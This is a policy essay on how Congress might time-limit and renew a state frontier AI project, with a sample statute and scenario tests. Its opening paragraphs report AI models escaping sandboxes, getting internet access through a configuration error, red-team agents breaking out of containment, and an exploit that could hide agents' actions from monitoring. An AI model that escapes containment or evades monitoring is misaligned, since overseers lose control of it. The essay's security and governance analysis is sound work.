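Some companies paused training in 2026 because of their own security problems, not because a law or an agreement required it. Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) that OpenAI had paused frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to contain it. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

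OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. If rivals kept their usual pace, that would use up 9% of a four-month lead. The company had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments, and they found previously unknown flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed these flaws before it resumed training on 1 October.

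This is decent evidence that a short halt can be worth the delay, at least when there is specific work to do during it. It is weaker evidence about a 60-day halt by a state AI project, since the most obvious repairs probably come first and each later day may produce less. OpenAI was also free to choose which work to stop. A lapse that stopped the security testing along with the training would have lost the lead and wasted the time.

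OpenAI could not count on its rivals to hold back during its pause. Reuters reported that Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days into the pause, and 9to5Google reported that Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September. The launches don't show that anyone sped up to take advantage, because both companies must have done most of the training before OpenAI stopped. Such an effect would also be hard to see over 11 days.

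According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI decided for itself that it was safe to end its training pause, resumed on 1 October, and announced this on 23 October. A competitor that had stopped in response and was relying on OpenAI's announcements would have stayed idle for 22 days after OpenAI restarted. Two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had also found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. A renewal vote would at least make the restart public, and could give legislators a chance to ask for the verification first.

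### Calls to slow down together

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei proposed a more coordinated approach, with outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the frontier needed pacing and promised to match that commitment, ANI reported. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, according to ETV Bharat.

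The companies first promised to accept outside evaluators, which gives up little or none of their lead. Evaluators can work while training continues, so a company can accept them even if its competitors refuse, but a company that slows down alone falls behind. This fits the idea that developers will accept a modest S on their own but want others to join them before they accept a large one. A government could behave the same way, but unlike a company, it can make all the developers in its own country slow down together, leaving only foreign rivals to consider.

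In September, the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on AI, due to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). After President Trump and President Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That agreement limits how each country uses AI, but both can comply without slowing their research.

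Trump also told the summit that the United States opposed "anything to control or stifle SI" (superintelligence). In July Xi had called for international cooperation on AI, saying that its development should not be a "solo performance" by one country, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). His proposals were to share the technology more widely, through open-source models and help for developing countries, and sharing it does not require anyone to stop developing it.

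Disputes over AI chips and export controls also continued, though Trump and Xi expected to meet again in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The agreements announced by then included no halt in frontier training, so neither side had a halt to verify. If Congress had passed a law in November 2026 that stopped a state AI project only once China agreed to stop too, the law would have let the project continue by default.

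## Draft and test a renewal rule for a state AI project

A President who wanted to start a state AI project in December 2026 would probably turn first to the Defense Production Act of 1950 (DPA), which gives him powers over private industry for national defence. *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) describes three sets of powers. The first lets him require companies to accept government contracts and fill them ahead of other orders, which he might use to get chips for a federal data centre before other buyers. The second lets him offer loans, subsidies and purchase commitments to expand production. The third lets the government make voluntary agreements with companies and keep a reserve of executives for government service. None of these powers sets up a laboratory, so he would also need money from Congress.

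### The law in December 2026

Most of the DPA expires unless Congress renews it. Congress let the Act's power to requisition property expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. Congress has renewed the Act at least 53 times since 1950, or about once every 17 months. It has also let the Act lapse at least twice in the past forty years, from October 1990 to August 1991 and from October to November 2025.

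The 2025 lapse stopped agencies from issuing new priority contracts, but the law firm Haynes Boone noted that they could arguably still place priority orders under existing contracts. An AI project with a large open-ended contract for computing might therefore have continued.

The expiry date has moved twice since. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) records that the annual defence bill moved it from 30 January to 30 September 2026. A stopgap funding bill then extended it again. The Senate Appropriations Committee's August draft, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), changed the date to 11 December, and the American Subcontractors Association's *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11* listed the DPA among the laws the bill extended. The bill passed the Senate 90 to 6 and the House 370 to 48, according to GovConWire's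 *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*, and Trump signed it on 2 September. Those majorities are weak evidence of support for the DPA, because members were voting mainly on whether to fund the government.

In April a committee approved a House bill, H.R. 7688, by 41 votes to none. The bill would extend the Act to September 2031 and allow priority orders only in response to a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. That condition would restrain a President very little, since he can declare a national emergency himself.

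Money was a tighter constraint. The Pentagon may not use the stopgap law's funds to start new programmes unless the law makes an exception, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary, *Division A*. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* reports that the administration had asked for $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, as part of a $350 billion package that the Senate could pass without a filibuster. By early December that package appeared to have reached a dead end, according to Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request ‘Cannot Be Cut’*.

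Two White House initiatives that autumn added no clear power to run or stop an AI project. On 29 September, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. The companies agreed to four layers of oversight: technical controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord is not a law and does not appoint a common auditor.

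On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force". Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) describes it as a task force to coordinate federal policy, with members from the Pentagon, the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office. It has 120 days to report on risks, opportunities and the government's role, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, and it is not a research laboratory. Trump had not said what powers it would have, according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*, but Clayton expected it to review current law and consider what Congress might do.

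In July, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down an AI system after a serious incident. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The bill covers systems that cost over $100 million to train, are offered to others, and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. It would probably not cover a state AI project that the government kept for its own use.

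The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act goes much further. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). It would pause work on AI systems trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations until a new federal department was fully staffed and had written safety rules (The Standard, *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*). The department could then order dangerous systems disconnected, modified or made inoperative (Tom's Guide, *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*). The pause would have no fixed length, so a President could prolong it by leaving posts empty. The bill would also ban superintelligence permanently, and Congress would have to act again to reverse that ban (Landes, *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*).

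Published accounts of these measures give no expiry date for a power to run a state AI project or halt private developers, though the bills' full texts or less prominent proposals might include one. A June draft from two House members did have a time limit, but it applied to overriding states' AI rules, which the draft would have done for three years, according to Broadband Breakfast.

### Running a project and halting private developers

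If the power to run a state AI project and the power to halt private developers had the same expiry date, a lapse would stop the government's project and let its private competitors start again on the same day.

| | Power to halt private developers in force | Power to halt private developers lapsed |
|---|---|---|
| **Power to run the state project in force** | The state project continues, and companies under orders stay stopped | The state project and the companies all continue |
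| **Power to run the state project lapsed** | American work stops wherever orders apply, while foreign rivals continue | Only the companies and foreign rivals continue |

The bottom-left outcome is worst for someone who mainly fears foreign rivals. Someone who mainly fears dangerous AI should worry more about the right-hand column, where companies can restart because Congress ran out of time. The phrase "default-to-stop" can therefore mislead when it describes a power to halt private AI, because the government's power lapses and AI development can resume.

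Halt orders may also be numerous. Congress could not handle a vote on every deportation in 1948, and it would probably do no better with a vote on every order to an AI company. It could vote on the power as a whole and give each order its own short life:

- *The Secretary may order a developer to stop training or operating a dangerous model for up to 60 days. A longer stop needs a court's approval. The power to issue orders ends on 31 May 2028 unless Congress renews it, but orders already issued run to their own end dates.*

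An order issued on the last day would run to 30 July 2028, giving Congress two months to correct a mistaken lapse before a dangerous model could restart. The main alternative is to let orders continue until the executive withdraws them. This would protect the public better if the danger lasts, but it could leave a company shut down for years without a hearing.

This deadline is easier to enforce than one on a state project, because a company that wants to restart has good reason to track the date, and the government would have to go to court to stop it from restarting. Most of the difficulty is in drafting the power to run a project.

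### A sample rule

The following rule is an example, with dates and numbers chosen to show how its parts work together. It assumes that Congress has funded the project.

1. *The President may run a frontier AI project only while this Act authorises it, and may use other laws to support the project only during that time. The project includes all training and operation of any model trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, if the government directed or paid for that training.*
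2. *The authority begins on 1 April 2027 and ends after 120 calendar days, unless Congress enacts a joint resolution renewing it. Each renewal may last up to 210 days.*
3. *Any member may introduce the resolution 45 days before the deadline. A committee may hold it for 15 days, and each house must vote at least 15 days before the deadline, without a filibuster. Members may amend it only to remove powers or shorten the renewal.*
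4. *Once in each period, Congress may use a similar procedure, with a vote within two days, to move the deadline by up to 14 days.*
5. *After the authority ends, no officer may spend money from any source on the project, or accept work done on it at private expense, except to settle contracts or carry out clause 6. A company that lost chips or computing time to the project may sue to enforce this clause.*
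6. *When the authority ends, the project must start no new training runs, pause existing runs within 24 hours and end operational use within 72 hours. For up to a year it may guard model weights, test security and monitor its systems, using at most 5% of the computing it used in the previous month.*
7. *If a panel outside the project certifies that a foreign rival's best model has overtaken the project's, training may resume for 45 days, once in each lapse. Each house must vote on renewal within 14 days of the certificate.*
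8. *At least 45 days before the deadline, the President must give every member of Congress access to a classified report on the project's abilities, costs, security failures and estimated lead. Contractors may answer members' questions directly. Without the report, the procedures in clauses 3 and 4 are not available.*

### The case for each clause, and for doing it differently

**Coverage.** The threshold of 10²⁵ operations comes from the Sanders-Casar bill, which would adjust it every year. Many commercial models probably exceed it, so the clause excludes models whose training the government neither directed nor paid for. Otherwise an agency might have to stop using ordinary office software. A drafter could instead name one programme in the budget. Auditors could check that more easily, but the executive could start similar work in another programme. The threshold may also miss a dangerous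 model if better training methods reduce the computing needed to produce it.

**The first period.** Ackerman's one or two weeks would suit mass detention, but an AI project would have nothing to show Congress that soon. The case for a full year is stronger, because it matches the budget cycle and good researchers and contractors may refuse to commit for only 120 days. But by the end of the year, members might be voting on a very different system. A drafter who cared most about recruitment could guarantee salaries for a year while keeping the 120-day limit on training.

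**The guaranteed vote.** Under clause 3, simple majorities can renew the project, and the President's allies cannot insist on an unchanged extension. On the 0-to-10 scale, the median member could cut a proposal from 9 to near 5. Keeping the filibuster would let 41 senators end the project. That has some appeal if the project could do permanent harm, because taking that risk would require more than a bare majority. But those senators could also threaten to end the project to get something unrelated. Either house can change its own procedures, so clause 3 makes a vote likely but does not ensure it.

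Clause 4 allows a 14-day bridge extension only if Congress votes for it. A later Congress could pass more bridge extensions, as Congress did for section 702, but only the first would avoid a filibuster. An automatic bridge would protect better against accidental lapses. But if it applied unless either house voted no, one house could shorten the President's authority by 14 days. That might create a legal problem because it resembles the one-house veto the Supreme Court struck down in *Chadha*. A drafter could avoid the problem by giving the project the extra days in every case, but this would just make the period 134 days long.

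The U.S. Congress's stopgap law offers a model for the spending bar. It covers "the initiation, resumption, or continuation" of a project and defines projects down to small budget items. A drafter could copy that definition but should not limit the bar to funds from one law, as Congress did. Clause 5 therefore applies to funds "from any source."

The DPA's approach is gentler because it lets existing contracts continue. A contractor will accept a lower price if it knows that the government will not cancel the work after four months. Clause 5 partly addresses this concern by allowing the government to settle contracts, so stopping would still cost Congress some money even if no more work were done. The right to sue comes from the ship example. A company whose chips were delayed because the government took its place in the queue has a fairly concrete injury. Unlike a soldier, it does not depend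 on the President for its career, though it may depend on him for contracts.

**The tiered stop.** A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model on suitable computers, so the government has to keep guarding them after a lapse.

| Activity | What happens at the lapse | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| New training runs | None may start | This is the main thing Congress has not renewed |
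| Runs already under way | Staff save a copy and pause | The project can resume from the copy |
| Operational use, including AI systems that write the project's own code | Ends within 72 hours | People who rely on a system get time to replace it |
| Custody of the weights | Continues | A thief would not respect the pause |
| Security tests and monitoring | Continue within the 5% limit | Staff can repair flaws, as OpenAI's did during its September pause |

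One alternative is to let runs already under way finish. This would avoid wasted work, but a President who expected to lose the vote could start his largest run the day before the deadline and continue it for months. Another is to delete the weights. Deletion would remove the risk of theft and make it much harder for the President to restart the project in secret. But it would also make a mistaken lapse disastrous, so members who wanted any project at all would accept almost any renewal bill he offered them.

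Security testing would be the easiest exception for the executive to abuse, because testing a model usually means running it. An outside inspector could measure whether a project stayed within the 5% limit. A project that had been using 100,000 chips could keep using 5,000. That might still be enough for some operational work, so inspectors would also need to see what the chips were doing.

**The rival condition.** Clause 7 can restart training without a vote, so the choice of certifier matters a lot. Clayton would be an obvious candidate because he oversees the intelligence agencies. But he also leads a task force whose job is to keep the United States ahead, and he told *The Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high". He would be under pressure to find that a rival had caught up. CAISI has tested Chinese models, but its staff also work for the executive. The best certifier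 would probably be a panel of outsiders whom the President appoints and the Senate confirms for fixed terms. The panel would use tests chosen before the lapse, which CAISI could run.

The more cautious version would let the certificate force a vote but not a restart. Estimates of the American lead in 2026 ranged from two weeks to eight months, so a panel could easily be wrong. Clause 7 allows a restart for 45 days despite that risk because Congress might be away when the certificate arrives.

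Clause 8 requires the President to brief everyone who will vote, because Congress repeatedly renewed section 215 while the telephone programme was secret. If he withholds the report, his renewal needs 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster. Briefing only the intelligence committees would reduce the chance of a leak, an important advantage when the report describes flaws in the project's security. A compromise would be to give all members the main findings but only the committees the technical details of unrepaired flaws.

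The sentence about contractors is there because of a recent directive. Defense Daily reports that Trump told federal contractors to notify the White House when Congress requests information about their government work, and to work with the White House on those requests. Without the sentence, a contractor that knew about a security failure might hesitate to tell Congress before the vote.

### The rule on a calendar

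| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 December 2026 | The DPA and the stopgap funding law expire |
| 1 February 2027 | The Super Intelligence Force's report is due, counting 120 days from its announcement |
| 1 April 2027 | Day 1 of the sample rule |
| 14 June 2027 | Classified report due, and members may introduce a renewal |
| 29 June 2027 | Committees must release the resolution |
| 14 July 2027 | Last day for both houses to vote |
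| 29 July 2027 | Day 120, when the power lapses without a renewal |
| 12 August 2027 | Lapse if Congress uses the full 14-day bridge |
| 24 February 2028 | End of a 210-day renewal that began after 29 July |

If a renewal reached the President on 14 July, his ten days to consider it, not counting Sundays, would run out on 26 July. He would immediately sign an extension he liked. If members had removed powers he wanted to keep, he could veto the resolution, but he would lose the rest of the project three days later unless Congress overrode the veto or passed another renewal.

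Some problems are also easier to see with calendar dates than with a number of days. Congress usually leaves Washington for most of August, so members who used the bridge would lose part of their recess. That may be useful, since it gives them a reason to finish in July. A 180-day renewal would have ended on 25 January 2028, with the classified report due on 11 December, so much of the time for reading it would have fallen over Christmas. The extra 30 days move the report to 10 January.

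### Four tests

The comparison rule lets the President run the project until Congress enacts a joint resolution ending it. To keep the test fair, it has the same classified reports as the renewal rule, the same guaranteed vote every 120 days and the same tiered stop if Congress ends the project.

**A distracted Congress.** Suppose most members want the project to continue but have too much else to do. For example, Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) lists government funding, transport programmes, parts of the Farm Bill and several health programmes that all needed action by 11 December 2026, while the annual defence bill was stuck in the Senate.

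If the same thing happened in July 2027, the House might renew the project while the Senate changed its procedure and put off the vote. The power would lapse on 29 July. If the Senate passed the renewal on 15 September and the President signed it that day, the project would have been idle for 48 days. With another 20 days to restart, it would lose 68 days, more than half of a four-month lead. The default-to-stop version therefore fails this test, which the default-to-continue version passes.

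The tiered stop limits the damage, since the staff would still have the weights and the paused training run. Leaders might also avoid the lapse by putting the renewal in a funding bill, as they did with the DPA, but then members would hardly have examined the project. If most members had wanted the project to end but never voted, the default-to-continue version would fail instead.

**A President who disputes the deadline.** Suppose the House rejects the renewal on 14 July. On 29 July the President's lawyers decide that the project's main system is defending government networks, so running it counts as "monitoring" under clause 6. They add that Congress cannot stop him from defending the country.

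If the project rents its computers from private companies, the sample rule has a fair chance of stopping most of it. The companies would want to know whether the government could lawfully pay them, an inspector could compare their computing use with the 5% limit, and a firm waiting for chips could sue. If the government owns the computers and its own employees run them, perhaps nobody outside the executive can refuse to help. The $46 billion request for government-owned infrastructure would have made this problem worse. A drafter who wants the deadline to hold therefore has a reason to prefer rented computers, although giving more outsiders access to the project may increase the risk of theft.

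Both versions fail if the project is entirely in government hands. The default-to-continue version also fails if the project uses rented computers, because the House's vote does not end the project and the President has no deadline to dispute. Even if Congress overrode a veto to end the project, he could use the same legal arguments against the new law.

**A rival may overtake the project during a lapse.** Suppose the project is 30 days ahead when it stops on 29 July, and a foreign rival keeps its usual pace. The rival draws level on 28 August. The panel takes a week to test the rival's model and issues the certificate on 4 September. Restarting takes 20 of the 45 days that clause 7 allows, so training resumes on 24 September with 25 days left. The project is then 27 days behind.

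The default-to-stop version fails this test, and an earlier trigger would not help much. To restart the project by 28 August, the panel would have to begin its tests on 1 August, three days after the lapse. A rule with a trigger that early would hardly stop the project. If the project had a four-month lead, the rival would not catch up until 26 November, and Congress would have plenty of time to vote again.

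The default-to-continue version passes because it keeps the project running. Continuing may still be unsafe, since a rival's progress does not make the project less dangerous.

**A majority opposed to a project the President wants.** Suppose that all the Democrats in the new Congress, who will have a majority in both houses, oppose the project and nobody else does. (Real opinion on AI does not divide so neatly by party.)

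Under the sample rule, both houses reject the renewal and the power ends on 29 July. Under the default-to-continue version, the same members pass a resolution to end the project, but the President vetoes it. They lack the votes to override him, so the project continues and this version fails the test.

Opponents could still refuse to fund the project, but that would matter much less if an earlier Congress had paid for the computers in advance than if the project needed new money every year. House appropriators criticised the administration's $350 billion package partly because they thought recurring purchases belonged in annual spending bills. The DPA also has its own fund, which can carry over up to $750 million of uncommitted money each year, and H.R. 7688 would raise that limit to $2 billion. A Congress that chose a default-to-continue rule and relied on its control of spending would need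 to keep such reserves small, or the President could keep paying for the project long after a majority had turned against it.
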